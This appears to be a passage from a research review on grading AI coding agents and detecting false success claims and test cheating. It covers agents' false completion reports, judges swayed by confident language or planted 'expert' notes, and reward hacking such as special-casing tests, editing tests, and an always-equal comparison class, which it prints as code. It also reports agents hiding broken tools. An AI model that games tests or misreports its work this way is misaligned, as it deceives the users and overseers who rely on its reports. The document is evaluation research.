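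*EvoWeb* (2026) compared a browser evaluator with people on 300 test runs. Where the evaluator's screenshots were enough for a person to decide, the two agreed 95% of the time. In the other 39 cases, the annotators opened the application themselves, and agreement fell to 38.5%. These were probably the hardest cases, but annotators who saw only the screenshots would have missed the problem. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) deliberately gave its annotators the same transcripts and database changes as its judge, which isolates errors of judgment but can't reveal errors caused by missing information.

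Judges that have to find faults without a checklist do even worse. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models explore 102 web applications with known bugs, and every model did poorly at finding them.

### The case for judges and the case for grading only the result

The best argument for model judges is that tests leave out much of what users want. For example, no test can establish that documentation is accurate and helpful. Tests may also reject valid work. A scripted test that looks for a button by its internal name fails a page that uses another name, which is why Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent.

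Half-finished work can also pass tests. On SWE Atlas tasks that ask agents to reorganize code, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the time if only tests counted. Pass rates on the required rubric items, such as removing the old duplicate code, were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Some of that gap may be judge error, but the tests could not have measured these requirements. Users also care about how an agent behaves. In AgentLens, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed more formal checks than Claude Opus 4.7 (87.5% against 81.2%) but scored lower on following instructions (50 against 75).

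But users mostly need software that works, however the agent got there. Anthropic warns that requiring particular tool calls in a particular order makes evaluations brittle. Such a requirement may also reward an agent that runs tests but ignores the output. A judge that reads the transcript also reads the agent's claims about its own work, which could sway the verdict. When a program can read the relevant state directly, it is usually the better grader. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that programs inspecting desktop applications agreed with people more closely than a model judge did, especially when success depended on details that screenshots don't show.

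The two arguments mostly apply to different requirements. Anthropic says that coding evaluations typically use unit tests for correctness and a model judge with a rubric for code quality, and add other graders only as needed. It suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack information. Grading the agent's path makes most sense when the path is part of the task, for example when the user asked the agent to get approval before deleting anything.

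### One run at four levels of access

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add an "Export CSV" button to a shop's orders page and change nothing else. The agent must also run the full test suite with `pytest` before it finishes. It ends with the message "The export button is in place and all tests pass."

| What the judge has | What it can now learn | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent claims that the button works and all tests pass | Pass |
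| Also the transcript | The agent ran only the three export tests, which passed. It also ran a find-and-replace command that printed nothing | Button probably works, but the agent broke an instruction and made a false claim |
| Also the files | The find-and-replace changed a heading on customers' invoices | Fail, because of an unrequested change |
| Also the running application | The page footer covers the button, so nobody can click it | Fail, because the feature is unusable |

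A program could find the skipped tests without a judge, if its author chose the right rule:

```python
# commands: every shell command in the transcript
# here it includes "pytest tests/test_export.py"

# Did the agent run any tests? This passes.
assert any(c.startswith("pytest") for c in commands)

# Did it run the full suite? This fails.
assert "pytest" in commands
```

A judge with access to the files and the running application, but not the transcript, would find the changed heading and the covered button. It could also run the full test suite to check whether the tests pass, but it could not determine whether the agent had run them.

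## Agents' claims and judges' verdicts compared with recorded state

A judge that can't inspect the end state has to rely partly on what the agent wrote about its own work. The risk depends on how often agents claim success after failing and how often a judge detects the false claim. Advani measured both on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks and AppWorld, where a program checks the database to decide whether each run succeeded.

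### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

The tau2-bench data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard, by eight model families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The database check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by checking each agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. The first list covers claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second covers admissions and handoffs, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if its message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

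| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The patterns are crude enough that "Your refund request has been declined" would count as a false success, because it contains "has been" and no listed admission. Such mistakes seem to be uncommon, since a human check of 200 labeled runs confirmed 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. The check left out the ambiguous runs, which make up about a fifth of all failures. Depending on what those agents meant, false successes could be from 36% to 57% of failures.

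The share of failures in which the agent claimed success is also easy to confuse with the share of success claims that were false. Most runs passed, so the 616 false successes were about 6% of all runs. If every passing run also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

When AppWorld agents finish, they write "success" or "fail" to a status field in a database, so their claims can be read without interpreting language. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

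The published counts imply that about 71% of the 2,014 "success" claims from the two remaining AppWorld designs were false, compared with roughly 7% on tau2-bench. Much of that difference comes from how often the agents failed. The AppWorld runs used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), which failed most of the tasks on which they reported a status. A current agent that passes most of its tasks would make far fewer false claims even if it never admitted a failure.

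On tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at around 30–35%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in that reasoning it tended to infer that an action should have worked rather than check the database. On AppWorld, the share was highest on the easiest tasks (88%, against 70% on the hardest). Agents that falsely claimed success on an easy task had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that reported failure.

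Telecom is the exception, with only 15 false successes. A plausible reason is that the simulated customer also has tools there. If the agent says the phone is working again, the customer can check and object before the conversation ends, but an airline customer can't check the agent's claims. The wording of the patterns can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be only 21%.

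But telecom also has different tasks and a different policy, and a support procedure that often ends by transferring the customer to a human would produce similar numbers. Because there is only one domain of this type, telling these explanations apart would require running the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. Advani also presents the customer's checking as a hypothesis.

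### What AUROC measures

Advani compares detectors of false success using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Suppose a detector scores three false successes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two real successes at 0.7 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a false and a real success, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give real successes higher suspicion scores than false ones.

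AUROC always compares one bad case with one good case, so it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are. Precision, the share of flagged runs that really are bad, depends on it heavily. If a detector flags a fraction *t* of the bad runs and a fraction *f* of the good ones, and the base rate (the share of runs that are bad) is *b*, then:

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A detector's flags are less often correct when false successes are rarer. For example, a detector might flag 70% of false successes and 5% of real successes. If half of all runs are false successes, 93% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 51% if only 7% of runs are false successes.

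### Five judges reading transcripts

For the judge experiment, Advani drew about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from tau2-bench. Advani converted each judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, and its confidence in that verdict, into a suspicion score. Each judge was tested with five prompts. One gave the full transcript, one left out the closing message, one supplied a checklist of things to verify, one removed all of the agent's own messages, and one instructed the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Advani also tested three of the judges with the full task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken.

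| Judge | Full transcript | Without closing message | Best of five prompts | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 | not run |

No combination exceeded 0.65. With about 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the differences between prompts mean little. Still, these judges were clearly not much better than guessing. The result for the task specification is the most surprising, because a careful reader could compare the list of expected actions with the calls in the transcript.

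Advani's explanation is that confident closing language misleads the judges. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated runs with phrases like "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with phrases like "I cannot". But this gap is weak evidence that the judges were mistaken, since a judge should be more certain that an agent failed when the agent admits it.

In a smaller test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, with the rest of each run unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Closing language can therefore mislead a judge, but about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same. Four of the five judges did slightly better without the closing message, but none scored above 0.64, so closing language cannot be the only problem. Many of these failures are probably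 hard to see in a transcript, for example when an agent makes a valid call with one wrong detail and the tool accepts it.

The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, doesn't show whether the judges could recognize completed tasks, so it adds no further support. The judges saw lists of API calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, but none from successful runs. Because all 200 runs had failed, a judge that recognized every failure would have no reason to rank one group above the other and would score about 0.5, as would a judge that guessed at random.

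### Word counts as a detector

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the same two benchmarks. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labeled runs which ones predict false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, a linear classifier scored 0.85 and one built from decision trees scored 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters also scored 0.83. The tree classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds.

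On AppWorld, the tree classifier used sequences of API calls and scored 0.95. But again the data contained only failed runs, so the classifier had learned to predict which failed agents wrote "success", which the status field already records. A monitor has to determine whether the claim is true, and only the tau2-bench result is relevant to that.

Two shortcuts could inflate that result. First, every false success contains a claim of completion by definition, while a passing run may not, so a classifier can score higher just by detecting the claim. Advani tested this by removing the 30 most important words and phrases, which lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and by removing the closing message, which lowered it to 0.924. These small drops are reassuring, but the classifier may also have learned which tasks agents usually fail, because the scores come from random splits of the data that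 let it train on other runs of the same tasks.

The other shortcut is the domain. Telecom supplies 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so a detector that used only whether a run came from telecom would score about 0.71 on the full dataset. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. After training on 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the linear classifier recovered to 0.79–0.83, while the tree classifier got worse.

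### Does the classifier really find 72% where the judge finds 13%?

The study recommends cheap classifiers over judges for monitoring, mainly because of one comparison. When each method flags the 10% of runs it ranks most suspicious for human review, the tree classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. However, the published precision figures, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, show that the two methods were not tested on the same mix of runs.

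The base rate follows from these numbers. The false successes among the flagged runs are the flag rate times the precision, and they are also the base rate times the recall (the share of false successes found). So:

```
base rate = flag rate × precision / recall

classifier:  0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 = 0.069
judge:       0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 = 0.446
```

The figures for a 5% flag rate imply that false successes made up 7.1% of the classifier's cases and 46.7% of the judge's. These shares are close to those in the two datasets. The natural mix has 616 false successes among 8,762 claimed or real successes (7.0%), and the balanced sample has 95 among 200 (47.5%). So the classifier was apparently run on the natural mix and the judge on the balanced sample.

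The judge could flag only 20 runs in a sample with 95 false successes, so even a perfect detector would have found just 21% of them. On the classifier's data, a perfect detector would have found every false success without using all its flags.

We can partly correct for the different base rates. The judge's 20 flags included about 12 false successes and 8 real successes, so it flagged roughly 13% of the false successes and 8% of the real ones. In 1,000 runs with the natural mix, 70 would be false successes, and the judge would flag about 9 of them, along with 74 real successes. If it flagged slightly more runs, for a total of 100, it would find about 15% of the false successes, with a precision of only about 10%. The different base rates therefore made the comparison invalid, but by luck they barely changed the judge's recall.

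The classifier's 72% has a more serious problem. Advani doesn't state which split of the data it comes from, but it fits the random split, where the AUROC was 0.94. A common simplification is to assume that the suspicion scores of good and bad runs follow two bell curves of equal width. With a base rate of 7% and a flag rate of 10%, each AUROC then corresponds to a certain recall:

| Detector | AUROC | Expected recall |
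|---|---|---|
| Tree classifier, tasks seen in training | 0.94 | 72% |
| Tree classifier, new tasks | 0.83 | 45% |
| Tree classifier, new domain | 0.67 | 23% |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 20% |

These are estimates, but the first matches the published figure exactly. A company that monitors the same tasks every day might get close to 72%. On new tasks in a familiar domain, the classifier would still find two to three times as many false successes as the judge, but in a new domain it would have almost no advantage.

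The classifier and the judge also seem to detect different things. On a set of runs that both scored, the classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.834, and a weighted average of the two scores, with a quarter of the weight on the judge, raised this to 0.855.

These results may not apply to judges in general, because the five models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only text to read. Newer judges may read more accurately, and a judge with database access could check whether a refund exists.

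### Late-2026 agents and a fresh judge

Two benchmarks from late 2026 compare much newer agents' claims with the recorded state. Both concern robot control, so their rates may not carry over to ordinary software work, although most of the agents are ones that programmers use.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) 30 simulated tasks, such as standing up dominoes so that they topple onto a bell. A hidden program used the objects' recorded positions to determine whether each run succeeded. The agent decided when it was finished and could also give up. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex in 70.9%. Of all completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

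Bai and colleagues then asked GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, to judge completion from the last camera images that the agent had received before it stopped. The judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true completions, respectively. In one run, Codex wrote that a domino had fallen during handling but still declared the task done. The judge identified the same domino as lying flat and rejected the run.

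The AUROC of a detector that only answers yes or no is the average of the share of bad cases it catches and the share of good cases it passes. The judge's AUROC is 0.83 on Claude Code's runs and 0.90 on Codex's, well above any of Advani's judges. But this judge had an easier job, because Bai and colleagues left out six tasks where the outcome is hard to see in a final image, and one more that neither agent solved. On the remaining 23 tasks, it only had to look at a picture of the end state, which usually contained the answer. If only 7% of Claude Code's claims were false, about half of the judge's rejections would be mistaken.

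In the Codex result, the judge and the agent were the same model. The agent had the images it needed, but in 92.1% of its false claims it had not looked again before declaring success (69.7% for Claude Code). This suggests that much of the problem is that agents don't check, and that a second look by the same model can help even without new information.

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, found lower rates. Their agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, and end a run by calling a function that takes a written report and an explicit yes or no on whether the task succeeded. Each agent attempted 25 tasks three times. Many attempts ran out of time or tool calls before the agent made any claim, which makes it important to say what a rate is a share of:

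| Agent | False success, of all failed attempts | False success, of failed attempts with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 13 of 38 (34%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 11 of 41 (27%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex thus falsely claimed success in 15% of its failures here and in 70.9% of its failures on the other benchmark. The tasks and robots differ, and 20 failures is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is how the agent has to report its result. An agent that must answer yes or no about success can easily admit failure, while one that must choose between "done" and "give up" may pick "done" because it has finished trying. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, developers could get more honest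 reports just by asking agents directly whether they succeeded.

The three agents were nearly always right when they reported failure. Of their 42 reports of failure, 40 were correct, compared with 120 of their 147 claims of success. This agrees with the small audit in *AgentSWE*, where the record contradicted none of the agents' reports of failure.

### Judges that can inspect the workspace

Several 2026 studies have given judges access to the end state, which should address the main weakness of Advani's judges. *AJ-Bench* has the cleanest comparison because it tested the same models with and without tools. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's overall F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

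However, the gains were largest on office documents, where a long list of clicks reveals little about the result. On tasks involving files and databases, which are closer to coding, tools added only 2 to 12 points, bringing scores to 67 to 73. About half the runs in this part succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score about 67 if success counts as the positive class. At least one of the two judges with tools therefore scored hardly better than one that approved everything.

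*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judge models on agents that operate a desktop computer. Three judges that only read the record, all using GPT-5.6 Terra, had F1 scores of 40 to 57 on whether the agent had completed the task. Four setups that could also run commands and open applications on the agent's machine scored 65 to 75. The judges with tools needed a live machine, so they graded fresh runs, and differences between the runs may account for part of the gap.

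SCOUT, the best of the four, works in two stages. A model first writes a checklist for the task without using any tools, and then an agent investigates each item. Before the first stage, Chen and colleagues remove the graded agent's reasoning from the record, because its claims to have finished may be wrong. This is a sensible response to confident language, though they didn't measure how much it contributed to the completion score.

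Even a judge that finds the right evidence may not base its verdict on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the transcript and tools to inspect the workspace. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three parts of *AJ-Bench*. Each judge graded a run three times to establish its normal verdict, then three more times after being told in an added sentence that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

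In one case, where the task was to move records into a new database, the judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, both with and without the false note. With the note, it still marked the run as a failure. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models sort such reversals by cause. The panel included Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges being tested. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in the runs where they had investigated longest, so telling a judge to investigate more probably won't fix this.

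Some details suggest that an agent's closing message would influence a judge less than an expert's verdict would. The false note had about half as much effect in the transcript as in the judge's instructions. On four of the five datasets, judges were also easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the dataset of real bug fixes, where false assurances of success did more damage. Brown and colleagues suspect that the passing tests shown in the transcript made good runs easier to defend.

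Brown and colleagues also tested simple remedies on Sonnet 4.6, including a one-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Because the note can correct errors, Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier reviews from judges altogether. Without the warning, though, a note that contradicts the judge does more harm than good whenever the judge would otherwise be right more than about 63% of the time.

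## Experiments with impossible tasks and visible tests

Agents can pass a state check with a shortcut, but the comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the check is correct. Ordinary benchmark runs don't show how often agents take shortcuts. To tell shortcuts from real solutions, researchers have made tasks impossible to pass honestly, hidden some of the tests, or broken something the agent needs.

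### Code that fits only the tests

Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answers for the tests' particular inputs without solving the general problem. Suppose the task is to convert numbers to Roman numerals:

```python
# Task: write to_roman(n) for whole numbers from 1 to 3999.

# Visible tests
assert to_roman(4) == "IV"
assert to_roman(9) == "IX"
assert to_roman(14) == "XIV"

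# A special-cased submission
def to_roman(n):
    return {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 14: "XIV"}[n]

# Hidden test
assert to_roman(2026) == "MMXXVI"
```

The submission passes all three visible tests and crashes on the hidden one because 2026 isn't in its table. Special-casing can also be subtler. An agent might write a real conversion with a bug, then add a line that returns "XIV" for 14 because it kept failing that test. A hidden test exposes this only if it uses another number that the bug affects.

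Now suppose the third visible test is wrong and expects "XV" for 14. A correct function fails it, so any agent that passes must have special-cased 14 or tampered with the test. If the evaluator instead keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one beside it, even a lookup table fails. But there is still a way to pass:

```python
class Anything(str):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True    # equal to whatever it is compared with

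def to_roman(n):
    return Anything()
```

This function passes both contradictory tests, the hidden test on 2026, and any other test that only compares the result with an expected string. Hidden tests are therefore not a complete defense, although one that checked the result's length would catch this trick.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made two impossible versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The "one-off" version changes one expected value in a test, and the "conflicting" version adds a contradictory copy of a test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. To confirm that the SWE-bench versions were impossible, the researchers ran the altered tests on the maintainers' fix and on the unchanged code. They dropped a version if either passed,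 which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They didn't check the contest problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. The cheating rate is the pass rate, so a grader that ran the tests as the agent left them would have counted every case of cheating as a success.

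GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. These rates include only successful cheating, since an agent that edits one test but fails another doesn't pass. This may partly explain why agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones.

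The models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheating runs: editing tests, special-casing, overriding comparisons, and storing information so that the same call returns different answers. In one run, GPT-5 wrote a class much like `Anything` above, with the comment that it equals any string to satisfy the tests. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the second call to a function returned a different database name.

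SWE-bench's normal grading restores the test files that the maintainers changed, which should undo most of the agents' edits but doesn't prevent the other three methods of cheating. Similarly, when Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, cheating fell most for models like Opus 4.1 that relied on editing them, while special-casing and overridden comparisons continued. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

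On the conflicting contest problems, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. When the prompt said only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain any flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The strict prompt had less effect on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human helped more there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

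Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that passing an impossible task is not always dishonest, because an agent given contradictory tests may repair the test and openly say so. In one of the published examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that the researchers had made wrong and added a comment explaining why. This broke an explicit instruction, but it also made the test correct again, and a developer could see the change and undo it. Passing with a class that compares equal to every string is much worse, because it hides a defect in the product. The cheating rate counts both equally and ignores what the agent admits in its final report, so it is best read as the rate at which agents broke their instructions to pass.

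### Do newer models cheat less?

All the models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the prompt and 37.5% with it. These figures suggest gradual improvement, but the problems differ from ImpossibleBench's, and both models also have successors.

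Phan and colleagues tested nine agents from late 2026 on tasks that look solvable and offer an opportunity to cheat. In the software category, agents had to fix a bug without looking for the known fix in the repository's history. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for it, while Kimi K3 did on 53% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. Agents that didn't cheat on the software tasks sometimes cheated on other work. Averaged over all ten categories, which included mathematics, writing and board games, GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate was 72% and Opus 5.5's was 11%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several newer models on matched non-coding tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted opportunities.

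Prompts against cheating still help with newer models, but not always. In *CheatBench*, telling agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, often lowered cheating rates, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 hacking challenges with the baseline prompt, 11 of them by cheating. With one of two prompts designed to prevent cheating, it passed 20, all honestly, so it must have been able to solve many of the challenges it had cheated on.

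### Hidden tests, judges and edit detection

Most real tasks are solvable, so a pass alone doesn't reveal cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting it on 154 contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, a test script and most of the test cases. The researchers hid 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

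The hidden-test detector flags a submission that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. Edit detection flags any change to the test files. The model judge reads the problem and the submitted code, but not the transcript, and classifies the code as a legitimate attempt, cheating or a "heuristic solution". A heuristic solution uses some general method but takes a shortcut, such as computing small cases properly and always answering 0 for large ones. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

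The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests were sound on 145 of the problems, for a total of 435 submissions. The published percentages imply that 12 of these passed the visible tests with code that was wrong, incomplete or too slow:

| Kind of submission | Passed the visible tests | Also passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
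| Honest mistake | 4 | 0 |
| Special-casing | 2 | 0 |
| Heuristic solution | 6 | 3 |

Grading by the visible tests would have accepted all 12 submissions. The hidden tests rejected nine, and the three they accepted were heuristic solutions from Claude Code that passed because the problem's test cases were poorly chosen. The zero in the first row is true by design, because an honest mistake that passed every test would have counted as correct. The hidden tests improved the grade considerably but detected cheating less well, since four of the nine rejected submissions were honest mistakes.

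Edit detection found one modified test script and five deletions, all by Gemini. The submitted code was correct in all six cases, and Gemini apparently deleted the files to clean up after passing. Grading by end state would have correctly passed the code, although few users would want an agent to delete their tests. Edit detection would have been far more useful on ImpossibleBench, where some models cheated mainly by editing tests.

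The judges did best. On the Codex and Claude Code submissions for problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Of the three detectors, only a judge could have flagged the three heuristic solutions, since they passed every test and left the test files unchanged. But by the published rates, only about four of these submissions involved special-casing, so even a perfect record is weak evidence of accuracy. Human reviewers also checked mainly the submissions that a detector had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so they could have overlooked cases that every detector missed.

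Judges had more trouble with the nine remaining problems, where the tests contained an error or accepted only one of several valid answers. One problem has many correct answers for the input 1, but its test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1), so passing without special-casing is nearly impossible. Codex special-cased four of the nine problems, Claude Code three and Gemini two. GPT-5 as judge missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though Gabor and colleagues consider most of these errors debatable.

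ImpossibleBench gives a less favorable picture of judges than research that found them highly effective and hidden tests of little added value. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating runs on contest problems, but on SWE-bench Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%. One likely reason is that repositories are larger than contest solutions. Another is that these judges read transcripts, which include the agent's excuses. For example, Opus 4 accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving "backward compatibility" by giving priority to an outdated setting, when the task was to stop using that setting. An agent's excuses can't change the result of a hidden test. Hidden tests also take few resources to run, so it makes sense to run them first and then have a judge read the code that passes.

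The current version of *EvilGenie*, from May 2026, adds newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all developers, cheating shows no clear trend over time, but it has declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that newer models can solve more of these problems honestly, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead, which the benchmark doesn't include.

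### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 much larger jobs, from a parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test runs one query that does all three. For each task, a reference program passes both sets. The benchmark's measure of cheating is the "reward hacking gap":

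Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden

Here *s* is the share of tests passed. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The agents improved their programs over many rounds, and nearly all of them ended close to 100% on the visible tests. Grading by those tests would have shown almost no difference between the agents, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores, depending on how an outer program chose which version to develop further. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Newer versions of these models may well have smaller gaps.

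Gaps also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly (*R*² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

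The most extreme case is a 2,900-line C compiler that Codex wrote. It consisted mostly of a table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs, which Codex had obtained by running an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

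Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't deliberate cheating. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

A gap can appear without any gaming if the hidden tests are harder. Suppose each feature works correctly 95% of the time and failures are independent. Tests of one feature then pass 95% of the time, but tests that combine four features pass only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, a gap of about 14 points.

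Zhao and colleagues' own case study supports this objection. They ran their tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. The compiler had never been optimized against their visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it accepted. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects an invalid program, while the visible tests cover only ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would therefore have a gap of about 20 points without cheating.

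Adding harder visible tests had mixed effects. The gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points when agents could see tests that combined features, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Many of the gaps probably reflect work that was too hard for the agents, since better tests should have narrowed the gaps more consistently if agents had simply been exploiting weak tests.

The gap between visible and hidden pass rates is a good measure of how much the visible rate overstates a program's quality, but a poor measure of dishonesty. A user who needs a working database can't use a program that fails the hidden tests, whatever the reason. But a developer deciding whether to trust an agent has to read the code or the transcript to find out why those tests failed.

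### Broken tools and missing files

In the experiments above, agents had something to gain from writing code that fits the tests. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, looked at what agents report when they can't do the work at all. Their 200 tasks involve reading, finding and downloading files in fields such as medicine and economics, so they aren't coding tasks, but the failures could also happen to a coding agent. They count a run as deceptive if it looks more successful in the agent's final report than in the transcript. GPT-5 judged each response against the task and the document. The averages below are for 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4:

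| What the researchers changed | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the file-reading tools | Answered without disclosing the problem | 63% |
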